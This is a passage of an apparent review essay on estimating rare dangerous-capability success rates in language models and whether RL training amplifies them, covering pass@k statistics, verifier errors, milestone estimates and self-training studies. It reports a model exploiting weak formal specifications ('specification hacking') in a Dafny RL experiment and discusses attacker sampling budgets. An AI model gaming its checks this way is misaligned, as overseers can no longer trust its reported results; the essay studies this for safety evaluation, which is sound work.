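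A related forecast covers many different prompts instead of many attempts at one task. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each prompt in a small test set was to produce a harmful output, then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the worst case in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That may be good enough for a warning, but an error of that size could mean predicting a 1% success rate when the true rate is 10%.

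### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt is correct, but someone still has to identify that attempt, and a majority vote cannot do so when the correct answer appears once in a thousand attempts. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried to pick out the correct answer by majority vote, by a separate model's scores, and by a combination of the two, but the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

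A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits sampling in another way. Let c be the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, and f the chance that it is wrong and accepted anyway. The first accepted attempt is correct with probability c/(c + f), however many attempts came before it. If f is 1%, that probability is 91% when c is 10%, 50% when c is 1%, and 9% when c is 0.1%. Extra attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't make the accepted answer more likely to be correct. To keep that answer equally reliable as c falls, the verifier must accept proportionally fewer wrong answers.

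In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit using programming problems with two sets of tests. The smaller set served as the verifier, and the larger one showed whether the accepted programs worked. Among the programs that passed the smaller set, those from weaker models failed the larger set more often. Even with unlimited attempts, some models could not have matched the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt.

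The researchers also asked when to stop sampling if a wrong program does damage. When the penalty for accepting a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. Easy problems yield correct programs early, so a program accepted after many failures is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty was small, more attempts were worthwhile, especially for some of the weaker model families. For an attacker, the penalty for an error also depends on the task. A hacking attempt that fails on a private copy of a program has almost no consequences, but acting on a wrong laboratory procedure could waste months.

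A verifier can also become less reliable when the model changes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong answers pass, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and 20% of its wrong answers pass. Wrong answers then make up 31% of what the verifier accepts from the weak model and 5% of what it accepts from the strong one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also warns that adding more language models as judges can let more wrong answers through if the judges tend to miss the same errors.

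Verifiers also reject correct answers. When Brown and colleagues ran the contest problems' reference solutions against the tests, 35 of the 122 problems had at least one supposedly correct solution that failed. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave different results on the same program. Such errors make a measured success rate too low, and faulty tests may explain why some tasks appear to have no successes.

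### One success and reliable success

Even a perfect verifier does not change the model's per-attempt success rate. As the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab pointed out in later work on SWE-bench, a system with high pass@k has a high success rate only if it can select the right candidate. At a 10% success rate, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of success on one task, but only a 35% chance of completing all ten such tasks with 22 attempts at each. Raising that chance to 90% requires 44 attempts at each task. A trained model that succeeds 99% of the time would have a 90% chance of completing all ten with one attempt at each and no verifier.

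### What a short test can establish

For a model that succeeds in c of n recorded attempts at a task, the Codex paper's unbiased estimate of pass@k is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three successes in 20 attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 6,188/15,504, or 60%. Evaluators compute this for each task and then average.

The formula works only when k is no larger than n. When k equals n, the estimate for one task can only be 0 or 1. Anthropic's 2023 test, which looked for one success in ten attempts, was therefore a very noisy measurement of pass@10. If a model's true success rate was 10% per attempt, all ten attempts would still fail 35% of the time.

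A run of failures also excludes less than one might expect. The highest success rate that n failures in a row leave open, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n:

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At the $1,000 per attempt that Anthropic's protocol allowed, excluding a 1% success rate on a single task would cost about $300,000.

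One success in ten attempts leaves the true rate almost as uncertain. The standard exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.25% to 44.5%. A 90% chance of at least one success takes four attempts at the top of that range and about 900 at the bottom. An evaluator who reports the rate as 10% could be overstating it by a factor of 40 or understating it by a factor of 4.

Combining several tasks reduces some of this noise. Anthropic's threshold required a pass on three of five tasks. A model with a true 10% success rate on all five would meet it 77% of the time, but a model with a 10% rate on exactly three and no chance on the others would meet it only 28% of the time. A model with a 3% rate on all five would meet the threshold 12% of the time, even though its success rate is well below the intended level.

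Pooling attempts across tasks can also mislead. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at each of ten tasks. After these hundred failures, its average success rate is probably below 3%, but its rate on any one task could still be 26%. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that conventional statistics often ignore how attempts are grouped within tasks and tasks within subject areas, which can make a model look more or less capable than it is.

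### Estimates from partial progress and expert help

Measuring a rare success rate directly takes many attempts, so evaluators have tried to learn more from each one. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) proposes two ways to do this. In one, the milestone method, the evaluator divides a task into ordered stages and starts the agent at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones. The evaluator then multiplies the stages' success rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task.

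Testing a task's stages separately can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. On a four-stage task called "Implement paper", two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten attempts at every stage. From those forty failures per model, Phuong and colleagues calculated that the chance of completing the whole task was probably below one in 2,700. It would take about 10,000 failures in a row on the whole task to exclude that rate directly at the same 97.5% level.

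Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) proved in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that splitting a task into stages and measuring each one separately reduces random error. Suppose a task with a 1% success rate consists of two stages, each with a 10% success rate. The typical error in the estimated rate is about as large as the rate itself after 100 attempts at the whole task, but only about 43% of the rate after 100 attempts at each stage.

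The other method, expert best-of-n, covers tasks that the model fails even when they are split into stages. At each step the model writes several possible continuations, the evaluator ranks them by the probability the model gives them, and a human expert picks the first one that seems useful. If the expert picks number i on the list, the estimate for the whole task is multiplied by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first continuation, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

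Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten harmless tasks that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o could complete at least occasionally, so that they could compare the estimates with real success rates. They ran 100 complete attempts at each task, 100 attempts at each milestone and three expert-guided attempts. Four of the tasks give an idea of the results:

| Task | Observed success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
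|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a program, run it and edit it again | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Solve puzzles hidden in a chain of folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

The milestone estimates were accurate when Højmark and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. When only the final answer counted, as it would in a real attack, the true success rate fell outside the method's uncertainty range on seven of the ten tasks, because the agents had reached the right answer by routes the milestones did not allow for. The relative error was greatest on the task with the lowest success rate, where the method's upper limit was 0.3% and the model succeeded in 3 of 100 attempts. This is only one task, but it most resembles a dangerous-capability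 test.

The expert estimates had little relation to the real rates. The formula multiplies the estimate by at most 1/2 at each step, even if every continuation the model offers would work. A task with eight trivial steps therefore gets an estimate of at most 1/256, or 0.4%. That was the estimate for the doubling task, which the model completed 96% of the time. A companion post, *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, sets aside a third method that considers only one model solution, because its estimate could be many orders of magnitude too low. All three methods tend to make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

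*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines how the risk grows when an attacker keeps trying, which the milestone estimates leave open. The growth depends on how much progress a failure destroys. Let p be the success rate at each of k stages and B the number of attempts, counting each try at a single stage as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is about B·p^k when p is small. If it keeps every completed stage, the chance is about (Bp)^k/k!, which grows much faster with B. An intruder who gets locked out after each mistake is close to the first case, and one who keeps control of every captured machine is close to the second.

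They applied this to the forty failures on "Implement paper". If each failure erases all progress, the failures show with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, that limit holds for only 10 attempts.

Both figures assume that the agent has no other route to the goal and that it does no better in real use than when started from a prepared state. They also assume that the success rate at each stage stays within its tested limit whatever happened in earlier stages, and correlated errors can violate this assumption. For example, if an agent finds the right approach in one campaign out of ten, and that approach alone determines whether it succeeds at both of two stages, multiplying the success rates from separate tests would give a 1% chance of completing the task, when the true chance is 10%.

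## Experiments that train models on their own rare successes

Sampling can measure how often a model succeeds, whether once in ten attempts or once in a thousand, but finding out how far training will raise that rate requires training the model. Most experiments that train models on their own rare successes use harmless tasks with automatic verifiers, such as mathematics and programming.

### Self-training on successes

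Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the basic loop in *STaR*. They showed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set. They fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, then had the improved model attempt the questions again. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and added that reasoning to the training data without the hint.

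GPT-J began with a success rate below 1% at adding two-digit numbers. One round of training raised it to 32%, and after 16 rounds the model correctly added numbers of one to five digits 89.5% of the time. The hints contributed to this, but they would not be available for a task whose answer nobody knows. Without them, the model stayed poor at adding numbers of a given length until it could add numbers one digit shorter.

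The same method did much less for grade-school word problems. GPT-J started at 3.1% and levelled off at 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them. The model learns nothing from failed attempts in this loop, so it stops improving when it solves no new training problems. The version without hints had learned from only a quarter of the training problems. A low starting rate was followed by near-mastery in addition but very little improvement in word problems. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin improving with this method even on addition.

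Zelikman and colleagues also tried to find more successes by making the model's outputs more random. The model then reached correct answers through wrong reasoning more often, and training on those answers made it worse.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) dropped the hints for a similar reason and sampled more solutions instead. Their models, from Google's PaLM 2 family, wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems, and the researchers kept up to ten correct ones per problem. In 32 attempts, a model with a 10% success rate on a problem has a 97% chance of solving it at least once, but a model with a 0.1% success rate has only a 3% chance. The models produced a correct solution to train on for only about 5,000 of the problems.

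The largest model gained 6.3 percentage points on new problems and reached 41.9% after three rounds. Most of the gain on new problems came in the first round, while accuracy on the training problems rose steadily from round to round. On programming problems, a second round worsened performance on new problems, probably because the model had overfitted to a small training set. The gains were largest on problems the model had originally solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and smaller on those below 25%. Singh and colleagues cautioned that the method might never bring pass@1 up to the starting model's pass@k at large k. Wei and colleagues later used the same loop on hacking agents.

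### One training example

*STaR* and its successors trained models on thousands of problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used RL to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. They concluded that the ability to reason was "already buried in the base model".

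One of the most effective examples asked for a wind speed, and its last step was finding the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The answer key listed 12.8. Before training, 58% of the model's answers were 12.7 and only about 6% were 12.8, the answer marked correct. Training raised the measured success rate on this problem to nearly 100% within 100 steps, but the model had mainly learned to prefer a wrong rounding.

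Training on one example still took many attempts. The model attempted the problem 1,024 times in each training step. Its MATH500 score reached about 70% after 60 steps, or about 61,000 attempts, and peaked at 74% after 1.9 million attempts.

Much of the improvement did not come from learning to get the problem right. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for any answer in the expected format, correct or not, its MATH500 score rose to 65.0%. Putting the solved example in the prompt, without any training, raised it to 59.0%. Before training, the model gave its final answer in the required box only about 60% of the time, and some outputs repeated a meaningless word. But a second model that checked for correct answers outside the box found almost none. The format reward seems to have taught the model to finish problems it already had the ability to solve.

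In other cases, the original model already produces correct answers that the scoring program misses. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared four released 7-billion-parameter models with versions that developers had trained further by RL on mathematics. On multiple-choice questions from other fields, 82% of the apparent gain disappeared when Lyu counted every clearly stated answer, boxed or not. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different method, almost all of the gain remained.

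Qwen models may also be unusually easy to improve on this benchmark. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examined whether this is because the test problems leaked into the training data. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. The survey also reports that random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are correct, raised the Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, random rewards gave a Llama model little improvement or made it worse. Some of the ability that training seems to bring out in Qwen models may therefore be memorization of the test problems.

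Wang and colleagues found much smaller gains with another model. Training on one example raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score from 40.8% to 45.8%, and training on 1,209 examples raised it only to 43.2%. The gain also depended on which example was used. The Qwen model almost never produced the listed answer to two of the problems, one because it was too hard and one because the listed answer was wrong. Training on these problems individually raised its MATH500 score by 9 and 18 points, while the other single examples raised it by 28 to 38 points.

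### Counting successful groups

With a pretrained model, researchers can't easily tell whether a rare success reflects a rare skill or a common skill that the model rarely shows. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues avoided this difficulty by writing all the training data for their text puzzles themselves. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time and otherwise does nothing. In 5% of games the lock has changed, so that the key never works and a hammer does. After k failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

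0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

This is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. Switching to the hammer is the better choice when it is above 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then switches.

The researchers trained small language models on 9 million games by a scripted player that switched with these probabilities. The models learned to do the same, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% of the time after two. RL then sharpened this pattern, lowering the rate after one failure to 10% and raising the rate after two to 77%.

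To make switching to the hammer after two failures rare, the researchers mixed in games by a player that kept using the key until it had failed four times. Depending on the mix, the training data showed the switch in between 1 in 23 and 1 in 23,000 of the decisions that followed two failures. Each RL run then made 102,400 attempts. At 1 in 23, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 did, and RL cut the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half, because using the key still won most games and so kept being reinforced.

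Near the boundary, as described earlier, a run usually learned to switch on all nine tested rules or on none. Runs with the same settings could end either way. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict the odds of this "take-off" before training from a single number. For each problem, they calculated the probability that one attempt by the starting model would switch to the alternative tool at the right time and win, and from it the chance that a group would contain at least one such win. Adding these chances over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups, D. A run had a 10% chance of take-off when D was about 10, a 50% chance at about 35 and a 90% chance at about 80. The curve, which they fitted to 400 runs, is approximately

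chance of take-off = 1 − exp(−(D/45)^1.5)

Counting successful attempts instead of groups gave worse predictions. One win with the hammer is enough for a group to push the model toward the hammer, and the researchers argue that a second win in the same group adds little. They tested this by dividing the same total of 102,400 attempts into groups of different sizes. Groups of 256 cover 400 problems, and since the lock has changed in only 5% of them, the model could win with the hammer in at most about 20 groups. Groups of 4 cover 25,600 problems, about 1,280 of them with a changed lock. The total number of wins with the hammer was about the same, but 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 and only 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

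Several groups can come from the same problem. When the model saw the same 400 problems eight times each, again in groups of 256, all ten runs took off. In another test, the researchers kept the number of groups fixed and reduced the number of distinct problems. Six of ten runs took off when the model saw each problem once, and all ten did when it saw each problem 32 times. Practice on repeated problems also carried over to new ones. After 100 steps with each problem seen eight times, the chance of a winning switch on new problems was 2.5 times its starting value, compared with 0.7 times in runs without repeats. A small set of practice tasks therefore did not prevent takeoff, at least in a setting where all the tasks share one structure.

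Dividing one run's budget among eight fresh starts reduced the share of successful cases from nine in ten to three in ten. The curve's exponent of 1.5 is further evidence that restarting hurts. If each successful group had its own independent chance of starting take-off, the exponent would be 1 and eight short runs would do as well as one long run. Instead, early successes make later ones more likely, and a restart loses that progress.

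The count of successful groups also explains why the model never learned the switch at 1 in 232, since the original budget produced too few of them. With four to eight times as many attempts, the model learned the switch in 15 of 20 runs, close to the 15.1 the curve predicted. At the fourfold budget, the curve gave roughly even odds, which implies about 35 successful groups in 410,000 attempts, or roughly one winning switch per 12,000 attempts. For a switch ten times rarer, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues estimate that even odds would take about 40 times the original budget, or four million attempts. An evaluator who trains a model briefly and sees no improvement has therefore ruled out amplification only at that budget.

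### From successful groups to attempts

The count makes it possible to estimate how much practice a given success rate would require. Suppose a developer uses groups of 16, the success rate is the same on every task, and every success comes from the behaviour that the developer wants to reinforce. At a success rate of 1%, a group contains a success 14.9% of the time, so 35 successful groups take about 236 groups, or 3,800 attempts. The same calculation for other rates gives:

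| Success rate | Attempts for a 10% chance of take-off | For a 50% chance | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 690 | 1,600 |
| 1% | 1,100 | 3,800 | 8,600 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 35,000 | 81,000 |

When the success rate p is below 1%, the number of attempts is nearly proportional to 1/p, as the theory of learning from rare successes predicts. At a success rate of 10%, many groups contain several successes, and the extra ones add little to the count. Smaller groups would help at that rate. With groups of 4, reaching even odds takes about 410 attempts instead of 690.

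Whether this many attempts is cheap depends mostly on the price of each one. Brown and colleagues paid less than one cent for each of DeepSeek's attempts at software issues. At that price, 690 attempts cost $5 and 35,000 cost $250. At the $1,000 per attempt that Anthropic's 2023 protocol allowed, they cost $690,000 and $35 million. These figures exclude the cost of computing the training updates.

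A 50% chance that training takes off requires 15 to 30 times as many attempts as a 90% chance of getting one success through repeated sampling. Training is therefore worthwhile only for someone who wants many successes or who gets just one try at the real target.

The table underestimates the attempts needed when success rates differ between tasks. If the model succeeds 10% of the time on a tenth of the tasks and never on the others, its average rate is 1%, but its successes fall in fewer groups. Even odds would then take about 6,900 attempts instead of 3,800. The table also underestimates the attempts needed when some successes are of the wrong kind. In the puzzles, the key won most of the games, and none of those wins counted toward D. If nine out of ten successes on a dangerous task were lucky guesses, a 10% success rate would count as 1%. The puzzle researchers could separate useful wins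 from the rest because they had designed the puzzles.

The numbers 10, 35 and 80 also apply to only one training method. Runs needed about one and a half times as many successful groups with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation or with a strong KL penalty, and two to three times as many with lower learning rates. Across 910 runs with thirteen variations of the method, the number of successful groups always predicted take-off better than the number of successful attempts or of problems solved, but the number of groups needed varied.

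Nobody has shown that the count holds for large pretrained models. The models in these experiments had between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, so the largest was about eighty times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter model. Size made no detectable difference within that range, but a curve fitted to the other settings failed to predict the results for a model size left out of the fit. OLMo-3-7B won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly because it replied with invalid actions, and the researchers could not yet run RL on it.

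One result from larger models suggests that a count based on success rates may not be enough. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, saved at different points in its original training. Both answered 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems correctly. After the same RL with rewards for correct answers, the best run reached 8.5% for one version and 55% for the other. These are the best of several runs, and chance plays a large part in such results, but the gap is wide.

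Mao and colleagues also trained two OLMo models on identical stored attempts with identical random rewards, so the attempts could not explain any difference in their gains. One model came from the end of general training and the other from slightly later, after some training on more carefully selected text. When the attempts came from the later model, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. How much a model improves from training on such attempts thus depends partly on what it has already learned, which an evaluator may not see in its success rate.

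### Rising reward in a program-verification experiment

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, describes a training run in which reward rose sharply from near zero. The tasks used Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks whether a program provably meets a written specification. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 programming tasks, in groups of 8 attempts, and tested it on 265 others. A program earned 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise.

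The mean reward on the test tasks began at 0.022, which could mean that 2.2% of the programs passed verification and no others compiled, or that 22% compiled and none passed. It reached 0.581 after 430 steps and ended at 0.539 after about 200,000 calls to the verifier. A mean of 0.581 requires at least 53% of the programs to pass verification, even if all the others compiled.

Tan then inspected the model's answers to five of the test tasks to check whether the gain reflected a real ability to write verified programs. One task was to solve a packing problem, but its formal specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned zero and passed. Another asked for the remaining area of a farm, and the model called a function in the specification that already calculated it. Tan named this "specification hacking". Five tasks are too few to show how much of the gain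 came from such shortcuts, but they show that the reward could rise without the intended skill.

To remove the shortcuts, Tan used another language model to rate the tasks and kept those with faithful specifications that did not give away too much of the solution. On the filtered tasks, the mean reward started at 0.003, rose to 0.247 after 120 steps and fell to 0.097 by step 150. At the peak, at least 16% of the programs must have passed verification. The final value could mean a pass rate of 9.7%, or no passes at all if nearly every program compiled. Reward on the training tasks also fell, so overfitting does not explain the decline. Filtering had made successes more meaningful but much rarer, which left fewer groups for the model to learn from.

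A further experiment used a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, and gave it up to four tries at each task, with Dafny's error messages in between. The share of filtered test tasks that it solved within four tries rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Tan changed the model, the reward and the number of tries together, so the improvement over the earlier run can't be attributed to any one of these changes. Part of the gain within this run came from formatting, since about 70% of the model's replies did not follow the required format at the start and only 1% to 2% did not by the end. The error messages seem to have helped little at test time, since 87 of the 90 successes in a sample of logged test episodes came on the first try.

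## Whether a low starting rate predicts which problems improve

Anthropic expects that if a model solves a task 10% of the time, a little more work will make it succeed far more often. Researchers have tested similar predictions on mathematics problems, using success rates before training to predict a model's average over many problems, its accuracy on a single problem after training, and its gain on that problem (accuracy after training minus accuracy before). Starting rates predict averages well and final accuracy moderately well, but they are poor predictors of gains, which are what Anthropic's expectation is about.

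### Averages over many problems

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and saved copies, called checkpoints, along the way. They then ran RL on each checkpoint. After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, and RL raised that to about 18%. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it.

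The 18% comes from runs that worked. For some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL brought no improvement under some random seeds. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same text started and finished with higher scores than the small model on harder problems, but it gained no more. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to the small model's original training increased its gain substantially.

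Pass@k can also help a developer choose which model to train. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models of 8 and 12 billion parameters in many ways, then gave all the versions of each model the same RL. They ranked the versions before and after RL by their average results on seven mathematics benchmarks. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the pass@1 ranking before RL scored between 0.69 and 0.78 against the ranking after RL, and the pass@64 ranking scored between 0.92 and 0.98.

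Pass@64 is the better predictor because it distinguishes a model that solves many problems occasionally from one that always solves a few, even when both have the same pass@1. Kang and colleagues found that repeating the same fine-tuning data many times could raise pass@1 while leaving the model with less to gain from RL. Across a whole benchmark, then, occasional successes suggest that a model will improve with RL, which supports a version of Anthropic's expectation.

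### Single problems on two small models

Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, tested the forecast one problem at a time across eighteen training runs, most of them released by different research groups. Eight runs started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Duan removed competition problems that matched ones in several public training sets, then looked at those the starting model solved in 1 to 25 of 256 attempts, or 0.4% to 9.8% of the time. The rank correlation between starting rate and average gain was 0.19 for the DeepSeek model and 0.29 for Qwen2.5-Math.

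A weak correlation could mean that the starting rate is a poor predictor, or that gains are so random that nothing could predict them. To tell these apart, Duan calculated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any predictor could be expected to have with the average gain across runs. The method is to split the runs into two halves, average each problem's gain within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. Random gains would produce no agreement. If two equal halves agree with correlation r, the reliability of the average over all runs is

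R = 2r/(1 + r)

and the noise ceiling is √R. An r of 0.68, for example, gives a reliability of 0.81 and a ceiling of 0.90.

The ceiling was about 0.9 for both models, and it stayed there when Duan used only runs of separate origin. It was 0.89 on problems from 2025 and 2026 competitions. So largely the same rarely solved problems improved across runs. But the starting rate captures only about 4% of the predictable variation on the first model and 10% on the second, calculated by squaring its correlation and dividing by R.

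The narrow range of starting rates might explain some of this, since every problem began below 10%. But for the first model, the starting rate predicted gain no better on problems that began between 10% and 50%, where the correlation was 0.11. Above 50% the correlation was −0.79, because a problem the model already solves most of the time has little room to improve.

The ceiling applies to an average over several runs, and a single run is much less predictable. Among runs of separate origin, the shared pattern explained 28% of the variation in a single run's gains on the first model and 36% on the second. Sampling noise explained another 5% to 7%, and the rest was specific to the run. Two people who each train a model once, using different recipes, may therefore see rather different problems improve.

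The gains were also small. On the second model, the ten runs raised the average success rate on these problems by between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points. Since every problem started below 10%, the average was still below 18% after even the best run. That is not reliable, but none of the runs used these problems for training, and one used spurious rewards. An attacker who could train on the target task might do better.

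### Final accuracy and gain

Starting rates look more useful when the outcome is accuracy after training rather than improvement. Suppose one problem goes from 1% to 4% and another from 9% to 12%. The starting rate correctly predicts which problem will have the higher final accuracy, but both gained 3 points. Final accuracy includes the starting rate, so the two are likely to be correlated even if training has no effect.

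On the first model's rarely solved problems, the starting rate correlated at 0.57 with final accuracy and 0.14 with gain. (The 0.19 above comes from a slightly smaller set of problems.) Duan also tried several other signals available before training, such as the probability the starting model gave to a correct solution and the success rate of a larger model. At their best, these signals captured 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy on the two models, but only 30% and 24% of that in gains. A study that reports only final accuracy can therefore make amplification look much easier to forecast than it is.

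### Learning from an existing trained model

The best predictor of a new run's gains on each problem was the gains from an older run. Duan measured how much one trained checkpoint had gained on each problem and used those gains to predict the gains of a run with a different origin. The average correlation was 0.52 on the first model and 0.34 on the second. The best signal from the starting model alone had correlations of 0.36 and 0.17, and a larger model's success rate had correlations of 0.38 and 0.22.

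Part of that advantage is an artefact of calculating both runs' gains from the same estimate of the starting rate. If that estimate is too low on a problem, both gains look too large. With a separate estimate for each run's gain, the checkpoint's correlation fell to 0.37 and 0.28, still higher than the alternatives, which reached at most 0.28 and 0.21 respectively.

An older training run helps predict which problems will improve because it shows how the starting model responds to training, which success counts from before training don't measure directly. That response differs between models. On 152 problems that both starting models sometimes solved, the average gains on one model had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gains on the other. Labels such as topic and number of steps accounted for only 2% of the predictable variation. A developer could use an earlier trained version of a model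 to forecast which tasks will improve, but could not rely on results from a different model.

### Low rates from unfinished answers

Some low starting rates have little to do with skill and instead reflect attempts that contain no final answer. Training often fixed this problem in the second model, which made the gain look like better mathematics. Duan's main analysis of that model therefore left out problems on which more than a quarter of the attempts had no final answer.

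Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, measured the size of this effect by comparing twenty released RL models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with the models they started from. When answers had to fit within about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in success rates came from how often the model finished within the limit. On the problems where RL had helped most at the 4,000-token limit, the starting model scored 44% and the trained model 68%, but the starting model scored 80% when given 64,000 tokens. An evaluator who sets a tight limit may therefore record a low success rate that an attacker could raise just by allowing longer answers.

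### The same starting rate with opposite results

Problems with the same starting success rate can end up far apart after training. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved each of two problems from AIME 2024, an American high school math competition, in 14 of 128 attempts, or 11%. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) tested a version of that model after long RL training. It solved one problem in 105 of 128 attempts, which fits Anthropic's expectation almost perfectly, and the other in none, which contradicts it. The results were nearly identical in each half of the attempts (53 and 52 successes out of 64 on the first problem, and none in either half on the second), so luck in sampling does not explain the difference.

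The same pattern appears at lower starting rates. The starting model solved 27 of the 1,060 problems in the test exactly once in 128 attempts. After training, one released model never solved 16 of those 27, and another never solved 12. On the problems that either model still solved, the success rate typically rose sevenfold, to about 5.5%. Some of the failures are due to chance, because a model whose success rate on a problem stayed at 1 in 128 would fail all 128 attempts 37% of the time. But when Yang made 4,352 attempts at each of 22 problems that had gone from some successes to none in a related test, 13 still had none.

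The simple theory of RL with a KL penalty, which multiplies every problem's odds of success by the same factor, cannot produce such a split. Yang's account adds a second effect, in which training also strengthens whatever the model already favours. Suppose that this effect squares the probability of each answer and rescales the total to 100%, and that the reward then multiplies the odds of the correct answer by ten. Two problems with a 10% success rate respond very differently:

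| The other 90% of answers | After squaring | After the reward |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer, 90% | 1.2% | 11% |
| Ninety wrong answers, 1% each | 53% | 92% |

Yang's data fit this account. On problems the models stopped solving after training, a single wrong answer made up more than half of the trained models' attempts, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems they could still solve. In Yang's comparison runs, GRPO raised the average share of the most common answer from 51% to about 84%. The mistake could also be hard to correct. When Yang gave a trained model the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to nine of the problems it had stopped solving, it finished correctly only 17% of the time. A 10% success rate may therefore be less promising when a model keeps failing in the same way than when its failures vary. An evaluator can check which is happening by reading the failed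 attempts.

A problem's response to training also tends to stay the same when the other problems in the training set change. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solvability*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 2,048 mathematics problems and classified each problem by how its success rate changed. They repeated the training on two smaller sets that shared 256 problems. The shared problems mostly received the same labels each time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the labels scored 0.78 across six patterns of change and 0.88 for the simpler division into learnable and not learnable.

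Zhou and colleagues then used a short trial run to sort problems with matching starting rates by how much they improved. Among the hardest mathematics problems, which the model solved about 0.15% of the time on average, the more responsive half gained 10.8 points in the trial and the other half gained 1.4. Training on the responsive half led to a best score of 43.4% on other mathematics benchmarks, compared with 33.8% for the other half. Logic puzzles showed a smaller difference in the same direction. When the researchers used the trial's results to decide how often to train on each problem, the main benefit was faster training, and the best score rose only slightly. It was 41.1% with this weighting, 40.8% when problems were weighted by starting rate alone, and 39.7% when they were chosen at random.

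### Problems that stay low despite successes

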